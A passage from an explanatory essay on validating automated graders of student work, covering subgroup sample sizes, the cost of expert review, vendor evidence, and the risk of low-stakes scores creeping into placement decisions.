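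Subgroup checks need many students too. For a grader that errs 6 per cent of the time, a standardised mean difference (SMD) based on 100 students has a margin of error of about 0.1, as large as the limit on the SMD. In a class with five English learners, the figure would be meaningless, so the teacher's plan relies on rewritten answers instead.

Even with all this evidence, the board shouldn't let the balloon question decide whether a student passes. It needs a whole exam to judge how the student would handle the tyre, the laboratory and the next course.

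#### The cost

Casabianca and colleagues accept that expert reviews are slow and expensive, and that an off-the-shelf model may save less money than people hope. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their design process requires time and expertise that individual teachers may not have, so they suggest ready-made templates and shared collections of tested prompts.

The objection is right about the exam column of the table but mostly wrong about the practice column. Writing 20 short answers and reading ten comments might take an hour, and a department can reuse the answers every year and with every new model. If only one class of 30 will ever answer the question, the teacher may do better to read the 30 answers.

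The seller of the grader should supply the more expensive evidence, because a company with thousands of customers can spread the cost. A school can ask the seller for results by subgroup and by type of question, and for the number of marks each figure is based on.

Low stakes can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. A teacher who starts with practice comments may later use the scores to place students in sets or predict their grades. The hour's work supported only the comments, so the school would need more evidence before using the scores this way.
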